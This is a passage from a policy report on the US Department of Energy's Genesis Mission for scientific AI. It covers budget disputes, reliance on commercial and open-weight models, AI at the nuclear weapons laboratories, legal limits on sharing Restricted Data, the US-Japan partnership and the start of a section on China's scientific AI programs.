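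Gil told Axios that the mission also needs a bipartisan law to last. Without one, a future president could revoke the order and end the mission, or put it under an international agreement, and Congress would not have to repeal anything. That makes Genesis easier to give up, at least legally, than a program established by law.

### What the department has demonstrated

The department presented the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July, a month before the 270-day deadline. FedScoop reported that the audience filled the room and waited through several delays to see a prerecorded video, and that some were disappointed it wasn't live.

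The video showed how researchers sign in once, choose a model through what the department calls the Model Access Gateway, generate a key and start working, without buying anything first. The platform will also offer the laboratories' datasets, agents that run simulations, and tools that connect AI models to other software. Researchers can add their own tools. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said the single sign-on had been both a technical and an administrative problem. That is believable, because the platform has to recognize users from many laboratories, universities and companies, each with its own accounts and rules.

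The demonstration was good evidence that the department had made its resources easier to reach, but much weaker evidence for the process that the order describes. FedScoop's account doesn't mention a scientific result, an experiment run by robots, or a formal declaration that the platform had reached its initial operating capability. Johney Green, who directs the Savannah River National Laboratory, said his staff looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges". Since the order only required the secretary to seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability, the department could reasonably claim to have met the deadline.

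The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026. The order requires it to describe the platform's status, how researchers have used the platform, and the mission's results, including "measurable scientific advances". The secretary must send the report to the president but doesn't have to publish it. FedScoop's interview with Gil, published the day before the report was due, doesn't mention it.

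Laboratory teams had prepared hundreds of datasets and agreed on standards for them, but Gil said in that interview that making the rest AI-ready would take "a huge amount of effort". He also said that many scientific instruments needed upgrades. Both problems affect the last step of the process, in which experimental results become new training data.

It is too early to expect much from the research projects. The small ones chosen in July run for nine months, so most of them won't finish before spring 2027. Gil said in October that the teams behind the 12 larger projects had "already demonstrated what is possible", but he gave no measurements. The goal of doubling productivity is hard to test. One measure Gil proposed to Nextgov was the completion of a scientific frontier model, but that wouldn't prove that researchers were making discoveries faster.

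### The charge that Genesis takes money from other research

Scientists began to worry about their budgets as soon as the department reorganized in late 2025. It created new offices for fusion and for AI and quantum computing, separate from the Office of Science, the largest funder of physical science in the United States. The science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the department would carve the new offices out of the Office of Science. An anonymous longtime observer told him, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

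The most specific accusation comes from Almeida (2026), whose article *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* says that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March 2026 that their program budgets for that year would fall by about a third. He wrote that Congress hadn't ordered the cut and that the Department of Energy was moving the money to Genesis. The article appeared on a commercial blog about grants, and it wrongly says the administration had asked Congress to cut the Office of Science by 7%. The department's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* gives the requested cut as almost 14%, from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion. Almeida's figure of a third therefore needs confirmation from someone closer to the department.

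Other evidence makes the general accusation plausible. Congress rejected the proposed cut and gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion for 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*. Congress gave no comparable sum for Genesis, yet the department found hundreds of millions of dollars for the mission in the same year. According to the Institute for Progress, some of this money came from the large tax and spending law of 2025, but most came from the department's regular annual budget, including money for work that the Office of Science had already been funding, and from money that the laboratories may spend on research of their own choice.

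When a new program draws on a budget that has hardly grown, there is usually less money for other work. It is hard to say how much less, because Genesis often funds the same sciences. For example, a Genesis grant to control an accelerator with AI still supports physics. The loss falls on researchers whose work has little use for AI, and on projects that the department would have funded if it had chosen purely on scientific merit.

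Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale University, told Riddle that in January 2026 the government abruptly ended the program behind a federal grant he was trying to renew. He then won Genesis money because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes, and he called himself fortunate. A colleague with equally good research but no use for AI wouldn't have had that option.

Critics also point to cuts outside the department. In Liu (2026), *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a former White House official under President Biden, welcomed the grants for the challenges but worried that President Trump had at the same time proposed cutting the NSF by 55%. The NSF had paid for decades of research that led to today's AI. Genesis can't be responsible for all such cuts, since the administration had other reasons for wanting them. For example, the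 department's 2027 request would cut its modeling of the Earth and environment by 76% and direct what remained toward AI and Genesis, according to AIP. An administration hostile to climate research might well have proposed that cut without any AI program.

The dispute bears on how willing a government would be to hand over its scientific AI. If Genesis were an extra program with its own budget, a government could close or transfer it without affecting the rest of its research. But the more of the laboratories' ordinary work the department funds through Genesis, the more of that work a transfer would include.

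Gil rejects the accusation. At the House hearing in December 2025, he called the work of the new offices "complementary" to basic science. He said that past investment in basic research had created the chance to build an industry, and denied that one came at the other's expense. A year later he again "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). He argues that AI and basic science can support each other, which few of his critics doubt, but this doesn't show whose grants became smaller. Finding that out would take a comparison of each program's spending before and after Genesis began. Gil conceded to FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding" and wants Congress to provide more.

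## Whose models the US laboratories use

Private companies train the most capable AI models that the Genesis Mission uses. Researchers at the national laboratories work with frontier models from OpenAI and its competitors. The Department of Energy is also developing an open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, with a smaller company. The nuclear weapons laboratories run AI on classified networks. The laboratories depend less on companies for the domain-specific models they are building through ModCon.

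If states moved all frontier development into a joint project, the effect on the laboratories would depend mostly on who trains each model and who holds its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A laboratory with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model for as long as it likes, but one without a copy has to send its questions to the developer's computers, and the developer can change the model or cut off access.

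### Commercial frontier models

On 18 December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including the leading frontier model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most of the others sell chips, cloud computing or software.

Each organization signed a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do together but usually doesn't oblige anyone to spend money or deliver anything. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) includes no payments, deadlines or penalties. The department described the signatories as "interested in collaborating". Some already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a request for information, in which an agency asks for ideas before it decides what to buy.

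Amazon was already developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Radical AI, a New York company that uses AI and robots to run experiments, had no active project with the Energy Department. Its chief executive, Joseph Krause, said the company "went back and forth" to fit the memorandum to its expertise, so the 24 partners' memorandums probably differ. The announcement contains one general promise, that products for Genesis will be "architecture-agnostic". Presumably they won't depend on one company's chips or software, which would make it easier to replace a supplier.

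Technology companies have since made larger promises. On 8 October 2026 eleven companies, seven of which had signed memorandums in December, pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission Consortium. That is probably most of the $2.5 billion that industry had committed by November. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Three frontier developers pledged about a fifth of the total, with $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. xAI was not one of the eleven companies.

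Amazon, for example, has pledged up to $50 million in credits over three years. Federal agencies and their research partners can propose projects, and the winners will share the credits, which they can spend under their existing contracts with Amazon's cloud business. The credits reduce what they pay for Amazon's services, while Amazon continues to own the computers.

Companies also take part in the research projects. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that the department required large teams applying for Genesis grants to include a private partner. Companies lead few of the projects the department chose in July, but Wilkinson found that more companies were taking part than universities, laboratories or nonprofits.

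The mission's own software also relies on the companies. The Department of Energy builds its agents on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", according to its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*. The Models Team is also to deliver frontier models tuned for the department and for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories. A laboratory that tunes a company's model still needs the company to supply a better one. Gil has also said that the faster research he promises depends on access to the largest technology companies' AI supercomputers, according to Broadband Breakfast.

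Laboratory staff widely used commercial models before Genesis began. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was available throughout Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

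These figures measure access and use, but evidence of results is harder to find. Los Alamos reported breakthroughs in materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid from the first year of its Venado supercomputer, but it didn't attribute them to OpenAI's models. The laboratories clearly rely on commercial models, but it is much less clear how much their research would suffer without them.

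### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The Defense Department also designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had asked the department not to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

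The Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026) in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. On 26 March a federal judge temporarily halted the president's order. In a second lawsuit, an appeals court refused to stop the Defense Department from labeling the company a security risk. In May, Congress's researchers still described the scope of the ban as disputed. By October, Anthropic was pledging money to Genesis.

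The laboratories had other suppliers throughout, as the department also had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its platform was meant to let researchers choose among models. Still, software that works well with one model may need changes to work with another. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask how difficult and expensive switching would be.

Under exclusivity, a laboratory that lost access to the joint project's models would have no other supplier of new ones, and would have to use open-weight models or older models whose weights it already held. It could also expect more disputes about permitted uses. Anthropic insisted on limits even though it is an American company, and a project that belonged to several states would probably have more of them, since each member could bring its own objections. Few governments would object to research on fusion or better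 batteries, but a member without nuclear weapons might well refuse to let a shared model help design American ones.

In return, the United States would get a formal vote on how the project developed and shared its models, which it doesn't have at OpenAI or Google. Whether that vote is worth more than a choice of suppliers depends on how often the other members would outvote it.

### Genesis-Science-1

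Open-weight models would make the laboratories less dependent on any supplier. On 23 July 2026 the department and Arcee AI, an American company that publishes the weights of its models, announced Genesis-Science-1, or GS1. It is a model for scientific computing that anyone will be able to download and adapt.

According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, a laboratory that holds a model's weights could run the model on its own computers, adapt it to a specialized field and keep the same version for years, without depending permanently on a connection to a company's servers. Researchers need to be able to repeat their work, and if a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun an analysis that used it. The laboratories already have some experience hosting AI. Argonne offers researchers models that run on high-performance computers, according to ExecutiveGov's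 *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

Arcee finds the computing power for GS1, prepares the data, trains the model and releases it, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). The laboratories supply scientific material, such as measurements, simulation results and research software. They also define the tasks the model should be able to do, design the tests and check the results. This is a much smaller role than they wanted in 2023, when they hoped to train large models themselves on their own supercomputers.

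Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from large amounts of text, computer code and technical documents. In post-training, it practices tasks and learns from experts' examples and from scores on its attempts. For post-training, Arcee will build "workbenches" that reproduce the conditions of real research. One might contain an old Fortran simulation program, a half-finished series of runs and several records that contradict each other. The model would have to decide which results to trust, what to run next and when to start again. It would then write a report and leave a record of its steps that a researcher could check.

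GS1 is closer to an assistant for scientists who write and run code than to a specialized model like AlphaFold. People will have to approve its decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the department won't give it general access to the department's systems.

The Department of Energy (2026) launched a wider program, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, on 7 August, with GS1 as its first model. The initiative invites universities, companies and laboratories to contribute scientific data, open-weight models, or help with adapting GS1 to particular fields. Reviewers check whether each contribution fits the program's scientific aims, who owns it, under what terms others may use it, and whether the contributor has experts available to support it. The laboratories' own material must first pass the department's release review, which should keep classified information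 out.

The 2025 tax and spending law directs the Department of Energy to work with companies on AI models trained on the laboratories' data. The department must make the models available to the scientific community, according to eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*, a notice that the University of Wisconsin circulated. The department could comply without publishing any weights. But a president who wanted to move this work into an international project could not cancel that duty as easily as they could cancel an executive order.

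As of late November, Arcee and the Department of Energy don't appear to have released GS1. The model was still under development in August, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models*. The first contributors had until 28 August to deliver pretraining data and until 14 September to deliver post-training material, according to the program's website, where the department also promised new application rounds every three months (Department of Energy, 2026). Arcee and the department plan to publish the weights with a technical report and some of the workbenches, but their announcements don't include a release date.

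The announcements don't give a size for GS1 either. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Arcee also invited companies to offer more computing capacity for training and testing, so it may not have had as much as it wanted. Arcee is far smaller than OpenAI or Google, and GS1 probably won't match their best models.

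If a joint project absorbed the frontier companies, the laboratories could keep using a published GS1 and, if the treaty allowed it, tuning it on their own data. Thousands of other people would also have the weights, so the model would be almost impossible to withdraw. Arcee might remain outside the project, but the compute threshold would limit the size of any successor it could train. Without new training, GS1 would fall further behind the project's latest models every year.

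Publishing GS1 would also share it with competitors, since a laboratory in China could download the weights as easily as Argonne could. President Trump described Genesis as part of a race for technological dominance, yet his officials plan to give away one of its main products. They evidently don't think all scientific AI has to stay under American control, at least when the model contains no secrets and other countries already have comparable ones.

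### AI in the nuclear weapons laboratories

NNSA is more guarded. Its laboratories rely on simulations to judge whether stockpiled warheads remain safe and reliable, and they already use surrogate models to speed up those simulations, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. Under Genesis, NNSA wants AI to speed up nuclear weapons development and to help it stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Five of its plants and sites belong to the Genesis consortium, along with the 17 national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

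On 1 December 2025, a week after the president signed the Genesis order, NNSA published a request for information, *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025). It addressed the request to AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks, so it didn't expect to build everything itself. It asked how to train, tune and run models on classified networks, how to combine general-purpose AI with domain-specific models that use NNSA's own data, and how to remove sensitive details from data. It also asked about prices. Answers were due by 23 January 2026.

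NNSA also wrote that it wanted partners to help develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". The Department of Energy's request for civilian models, *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), also uses the word "self-improving". The word may mean only that a model would keep learning from new experiments and simulations. But some supporters of international control particularly fear AI that makes itself more capable, so they would want to know exactly what the weapons laboratories intended.

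The laboratories already use a commercial model for classified work. In 2025 Los Alamos moved Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and AI chips, to a classified network. By August it was running OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine. Los Alamos listed plutonium aging and protection against biological threats among the subjects of their work. OpenAI had arranged the model's installation with Microsoft, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

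Researchers can't send classified questions over the internet to OpenAI's servers, so Venado, a government computer, must hold its own copy of the OpenAI model's weights. If a joint project absorbed OpenAI, that copy would still work. Replacing it would be much harder, because the project would have to deliver the weights of its newest model to a nuclear weapons laboratory, which would run them on a network that international inspectors couldn't enter. Some members would object to the purpose, and the project's security staff would have good reason to object to the loss of control.

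The weapons laboratories have also trained their own language model, a prototype called Chandler, partly in response to the limits of commercial models. Siva Rajamanickam, who led the project at Sandia, said commercial models often did poorly on questions about NNSA's work because their developers had never had access to its data, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*.

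Each of the three laboratories has data that it can't easily share even with the other two, so they used federated learning. Each laboratory trained a copy of the same model on its own data, which changed the copy's weights. The laboratories then exchanged the weights, but not the data, and software averaged them. If a weight had become 0.2 at Sandia, 0.3 at Los Alamos and 0.4 at Livermore, a simple average would make it 0.3 in the shared model. Each laboratory then continued training from the averaged model, and they repeated the process.

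The experiment showed that the method works across three sites with different computers, but not that the resulting model is as good as a frontier model. The data may not have been classified. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation program, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data. NNSA would still need that ability under any joint project, because the classified data would have to stay with the agency.

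An international project might also need help from the weapons laboratories. In August 2025 NNSA and Anthropic began work on a tool to detect whether people were using AI to learn about nuclear weapons for harmful purposes, according to Salem. A developer has trouble building such a tool alone because its staff don't know which details are dangerous, and the government can't tell them all of them. A joint project would have the same problem with its own models, so it would need NNSA or another country's weapons experts to test them.

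### Restricted Data and export rules

American law would keep an international project out of most of the weapons laboratories' AI work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it secret, until the government removes it from the category. Since models can leak their training data, the weights of a model trained on warhead designs would almost certainly be Restricted Data too.

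The act does let the president share some of this information abroad. He can share data on civilian uses of nuclear energy, but not weapons designs, with other countries or groups of countries. He can give allies and regional defense organizations such as NATO information they need for military planning and training. He can share weapons design data only with a country that has already made substantial progress on its own nuclear weapons. Britain receives such data under a 1958 agreement. Each kind of sharing requires a formal agreement, which Congress can review.

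A joint frontier project would not qualify for the weapons data under any of these provisions, because it would be neither a nuclear-armed country nor a defense alliance. Congress would have to amend the act before the project could train on that data. A treaty approved by the Senate might have the same legal effect, but a president couldn't make the change alone.

Export rules cover much of the laboratories' unclassified work. The Department of Energy controls exports of civilian nuclear technology, the State Department controls technical data about weapons, and the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses. All three can grant licenses, so officials could open some of this work to an international project without asking Congress. But a license usually covers a particular recipient and purpose. A project with staff from dozens of countries, training models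 on a constant supply of new data, would need far broader permission.

China's membership would add a legal obstacle. A 1990 law suspends licenses for exporting weapons and weapons data to China. The president can lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest, but he would have to defend that decision in public.

The laboratories trained Chandler together without exchanging data, which suggests a possible way around these rules. Several countries could in theory do the same, each keeping its secrets at home. The law would still be an obstacle, because the countries would exchange weights, and American weights trained on Restricted Data would contain some of that data. Even the three weapons laboratories, which all belong to NNSA, had to sign a memorandum before sharing weights with each other. They are still working on how to keep Chandler from memorizing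 its training data.

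## Japan's entry into the Genesis Mission

On 4 June 2026 Japan became the first foreign country to join the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil signed the agreement for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Two Japanese ministries signed it too: the industry ministry and the ministry for science and education, known as MEXT. Trump's executive order had only one sentence on international cooperation, in which he asked his science adviser to look for opportunities. Gil said the adviser's office took part in the months of work that led to the deal.

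Japan is about the easiest partner the mission could have found because it is a treaty ally and its laboratories have worked with American ones for decades. Other countries are unlikely to get much better terms, so the agreement gives a fair idea of how far the United States is willing to open the program.

### The terms

According to DOE's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), DOE and MEXT each plan to invest $500 million over five years, "subject to the availability of future appropriations". Eleven joint teams will include 12 of the 17 national laboratories, one DOE user facility and 12 Japanese research institutions. They will work on quantum information science, fusion, biotechnology, advanced materials, particle physics and autonomous laboratories, where AI and robots run experiments.

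The governments signed a statement of intent, which is no more binding than the companies' memorandums. The $1 billion is not all cash. Gil explained that each country's share reflects what it brings, including computing, data, facilities and expertise, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts*. (The article mistakenly puts each share at $500,000, which doesn't match its $1 billion total.) If the whole sum were cash for eleven teams, each would get about $90 million, compared with about $13 million for the average large Genesis award. The amount of new research money is probably much less than $1 billion.

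The American share also depends on Congress. Spread evenly, it comes to $100 million a year, about a fifth of the maximum the Senate committee's draft would allow for all Genesis work in 2027.

Much of the cooperation predates Genesis. In April 2024, four weeks before he announced FASST, David Turk signed an arrangement on supercomputing and AI with Japan's science minister, Masahito Moriyama. It replaced a 2014 arrangement on computer science and software (MEXT, 2024). In October 2025, under President Trump, the two governments signed the US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, and DOE says the Genesis partnership builds on it. The Japanese text, *日本国政府とアメリカ合衆国政府との間の技術繁栄ディールについての協力に関する覚書* (Cabinet Office, 2025), covers AI policy and exports as well as stronger protection for critical technologies. The working relationship has continued through one change of president, which is some reassurance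 about a non-binding agreement.

### What the two countries pool

The teams can use DOE's supercomputers and Fugaku, a machine at Japan's research institute RIKEN that was the world's fastest from 2020 to 2022. Japan gains access to more computing power than it contributes. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, is about three times as fast as Fugaku, which has no GPUs and is therefore less suitable for training large AI models.

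MEXT's *日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (2026), a set of slides summarizing the signed statement, says that in joint research, Japan and the United States may each use the other's computing resources on the same conditions as that country's own researchers. FedScoop describes the rule more broadly, as giving researchers the same permissions and approvals that domestic researchers receive. MEXT's version is safer to rely on because the ministry signed the statement.

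On that reading, a RIKEN physicist on a joint team would request time on Frontier under the same rules as a colleague from an American university, though neither would be guaranteed any particular amount. The change may be smaller than it seems, because INCITE, DOE's large annual competition for supercomputer time, already accepts applicants from anywhere in the world. A statement of intent also can't waive US export law, so a Japanese researcher might still need a license where an American wouldn't.

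The projects are the other thing the countries share. Gil told the audience at the signing that the teams would tackle 11 of the 26 Genesis challenges, including a recent addition on mathematics. MEXT's slides list the 11 areas and the original 26 challenges, and the two lists don't quite line up. Eight areas have a clear counterpart:

- biotechnology
- fusion
- the physics of everything from quarks to the cosmos
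- particle accelerators
- materials designed for a predictable function
- autonomous laboratories
- advanced manufacturing
- water supplies for energy

A ninth subject, next-generation computing, overlaps with several of the 26 American challenges. The remaining two, edge and cloud computing and AI for mathematics, have no counterpart among them. The governments evidently chose subjects that suited both of them rather than simply dividing up the American list. The original water challenge was to predict supplies inside the United States, and the joint version doesn't mention the country.

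Two early projects build on existing strengths. RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) plan to develop autonomous laboratories with DOE's laboratories. RIKEN and two Japanese accelerator centers, KEK and J-PARC, will work on accelerator technology. Japan has instruments and measurements in these fields that American researchers want, which may matter more to DOE than time on Fugaku.

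### What stays outside

The partnership does not cover nuclear weapons. MEXT places seven of the 26 challenges in a group for nuclear security and deterrence, and none of the 11 joint areas comes from that group. The joint areas also exclude a separate challenge on materials for strategic deterrence. American law on Restricted Data would have kept Japan out of most of this work anyway, and Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear research to peaceful purposes. The Defense Department's challenge on weapons components was added to the mission in July, after the two governments had settled their list.

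Several challenges about American industry are also missing, such as securing US supplies of critical minerals, moving chip production back to the United States and leading the world in data centers. A foreign partner has little reason to pay for those.

Neither DOE's announcement nor MEXT's summary mentions model weights. If a joint team trained a materials model on measurements from NIMS and Argonne, using an American supercomputer, someone would have to decide whether both institutes may keep the weights and whether an American company in the Genesis consortium may use them. NIMS might also want to withdraw its data later, but there is no simple way to remove a set of measurements from a trained model.

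Yasuyoshi Kakita, the MEXT vice-minister who signed for the ministry, said at the signing that the two governments were still discussing how to handle and share important data, according to FedScoop. This is a large gap because data largely determine what a domain-specific scientific model can do. It is also understandable, because the researchers had begun to define their projects only in April.

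Japan won't need to negotiate for the weights of Genesis-Science-1, since RIKEN can download them once Arcee publishes them. But permission to use DOE's supercomputers doesn't include permission to use the frontier models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply to Genesis, and neither government has announced terms for those models.

The United States still controls the platform. Trump's order puts the secretary of energy in charge of it, and neither DOE nor MEXT describes any body in which Japan would have a vote. Japan does have a say over the joint research. FedScoop quotes Gil as saying that bilateral working groups define the scope of each collaboration and its leading researchers, which gives Japan a good deal of influence over eleven sets of projects. Members of a joint frontier project would expect to decide together which models to train and who may use them. The United States hasn't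 offered that even to Japan, though Japan may not have asked for it.

### Who else may join

Gil said at the signing that he expected to announce more partners later in 2026. He said they would have to be "strong allies of the United States that share our values toward scientific integrity" and be committed to democratic values. The department, he said, was "not seeking to just generically sign pieces of paper".

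These criteria rule out China and Russia. Read strictly, they would also exclude democracies not allied with the United States, such as India and Switzerland, and friendly governments that aren't democratic. But Gil was speaking at a press event, and no law or treaty defines a "strong ally" for this purpose. The department could interpret the phrase loosely if a country had something the department wanted.

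China's exclusion is deliberate. The Nation Thailand's *Japan joins US Genesis Mission with US$1bn AI science funding drive* lists keeping both countries' technological advantage over China among the program's aims. Gil said the partners would "cement our status as global leaders in technology", according to Japan Today. An international project that included China would need a different justification. Governments sometimes make agreements with rivals that they would never make with partners, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms, so the Genesis criteria don't show whom Washington would accept in a treaty on frontier AI. But they do suggest that it would keep its scientific program out of a treaty that included China.

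No second country appears to have joined by late November. DOE's September list of recent Genesis news included no new country, and FedScoop's 24 November review of the mission's first year covers companies, universities and federal agencies but no new foreign government. This evidence is weak because neither source was meant to list countries. Gil also still had a few weeks to meet his timetable.

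South Korea has come closest to an arrangement like Japan's. *U.S. and Korea solidify AI-energy pact* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the Korea Institute of Energy Research held workshops with Livermore and the National Laboratory of the Rockies in March 2026. The institute had signed a memorandum with the Rockies laboratory in January 2025 and another with Livermore a year later. The researchers identified joint projects that fit both Genesis and K-Moonshot, South Korea's program of 12 research missions over ten years, and they plan to form an advisory committee with Livermore.

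These agreements are between institutes, which can evidently cooperate across borders without their governments joining anything, although the article's headline describes the two national programs as joining forces. The agreements include nothing like Japan's $500 million or its equal access to computers. South Korea is a democracy and a treaty ally, so it would easily meet Gil's criteria, and its absence from the list of partner countries probably has more to do with money and timing than with eligibility. The first of the two memorandums also predates Genesis by ten months.

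### What Japan wants from it

Kakita publicly explained the partnership by saying that working with the United States is especially important because it is Japan's ally and is strong in science. He also told DOE that the partnership would strengthen research in both countries.

Makoto Gonokami, the president of RIKEN, explained the partnership more fully the day after the signing in *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership* (Gonokami, 2026). He calls it an investment with "exceptionally high leverage" because it would bring the results of both countries' research back to Japan. He also says that no nation can work out the principles of AI and steer its development alone, which is close to the reasoning behind a joint frontier project. He wants research platforms to be "accessible to all".

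He concludes, however, that Japan's role in Genesis is to practice a new form of "AI sovereignty". He argues that this requires each country to keep the research and company data its knowledge rests on, develop its own scientific AI, and maintain a national computing infrastructure to support it. With all three, a country can make independent judgments within an international partnership.

Gonokami presents these as conditions for success and doesn't accuse the United States, but they show where he thinks Japan could lose. The mission includes many of the leading American AI companies, and Japanese manufacturers hold valuable data on materials and production that competitors would like to see. He describes Genesis as a place to share data while protecting each other's information, and asks for "open and closed management", which means publishing as much science as possible while keeping confidential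 what must be. The two governments were still negotiating the rules that would make this possible.

MEXT's strategy for AI in science, adopted in March 2026, similarly aims to secure Japan's international advantage and "strategic autonomy", according to the ministry's science diplomacy presentation, *戦略的科学技術外交の推進について* (2026). The ministry also wants Japan to become technologically indispensable. The two goals support each other because indispensability gives partners a reason to stay, and autonomy lets Japan carry on if one withdraws.

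### Japan's own program

Japan didn't fold its program into Genesis. The flagship of the March strategy is a research fund called ARiSE, with ¥32 billion (roughly $200 million) from the 2025 supplementary budget. MEXT set it three targets for the next three years:

- an AI-driven system with the potential to develop new materials ten times faster than today
- a foundation model that helps design biological products and drugs
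- AI agents and models that automate work at large research facilities and analyze the data

MEXT planned to spend about ¥10 billion on the materials target and about ¥4 billion, an eighth of the total budget, on 20 smaller projects in a category that emphasizes work with researchers from allied and like-minded countries. Research was due to begin in October 2026.

ARiSE and the partnership may overlap. MEXT is considering expanding ARiSE to support its next steps, which include closer cooperation with Genesis. Japan could therefore be counting some spending on its own program toward its $500 million, much as American agencies counted existing resources toward their $5 billion.

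Japan is also developing a successor to Fugaku, called Fugaku NEXT, to run AI and conventional simulations together. Fugaku NEXT is the national computing infrastructure Gonokami has in mind, but it can't fully guarantee Japan's independence, because RIKEN is designing it with the American chipmaker Nvidia as well as Fujitsu. Japan also has no company that can match OpenAI or Google in frontier models. The country's scientific program can survive the end of Genesis, but it would have more trouble without American chips and general-purpose models.

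A joint frontier project would require the United States to give up control of an industry it leads. Japan would give up much less and might gain a vote over models it now has to buy, provided that the project left ARiSE, Fugaku NEXT and the country's research data alone.

The ministry is also building ties with other countries. Ten days after the Genesis signing, Japan and Britain announced a technology partnership that includes joint research on AI for science. In May, Japan and Australia had agreed to look for ways to ease access to each other's important research facilities. Japan and Vietnam plan to develop language models together, with Japan supplying the computing power and expertise.

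## China's state programs for scientific AI

Gil's criteria for Genesis partners exclude China, which has its own large effort in scientific AI. The science ministry began a national program in 2023, more than two years before Trump launched Genesis. Ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, state-backed laboratories, cities and companies all build scientific AI under shared policies, with no single department in charge. They publish many of their models, but the state restricts access to the data.

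### From the 2023 program to the Five-Year Plan

In March 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, launched a program called AI for Science. According to *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023), it covers basic subjects such as mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy, and applied ones such as drug discovery and new materials. Its stated purpose was to carry out an earlier AI development plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, according to *China aims to move ahead in AI race* (Global Times, 2023).

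In an interview about the program with the state news agency Xinhua (Yunnan Daily, 2023), Xu Bo, director of the Academy's Institute of Automation, called AI a new way of doing science, after experiment, theory and computation. He said China already had the data, computing power and many uses for AI, but needed to improve its overall planning, its design of large systems and cooperation between disciplines. His case for state action was therefore about coordination. Argonne made a similar complaint that year about teams each writing their own program.

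A few days later, on 31 March, the NSFC published a guide for grant applicants, *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告* (2023). The foundation wants China to hold a leading position in a new round of international competition in science. It also asks applicants to build open-source scientific databases and libraries of physical models, which competitors could use too. Chinese policy has combined these two aims since.

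The State Council followed with its "AI Plus" opinions, approved on 31 July 2025 and dated 21 August, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Such opinions are instructions to ministries and local governments, not laws. The Chinese text lists science and technology first among six areas, which also include industry and global cooperation. It calls for faster construction and use of large scientific models, AI upgrades for research facilities, and open, shared, high-quality datasets.

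The opinions begin with numerical targets that have little to do with science. More than 70% of the relevant users should have new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council set no deadline for a scientific platform comparable to the 270-day deadline in Trump's order. It did address practical obstacles, including rights over training data, payment for data and the release of publicly funded datasets, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*.

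The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this approach. In its proposals for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Communist Party called for AI to lead a change in how scientists do research. The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság reports that the plan prioritizes using AI models for complex scientific problems (*Valós fordulat, vagy csak egy új megközelítés?* (2026)). The plan also devotes a chapter to opening up to the outside world, according to Global Times' *China’s latest AI scientific model highlights unique open-source ecosystem*.

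### Who does the work

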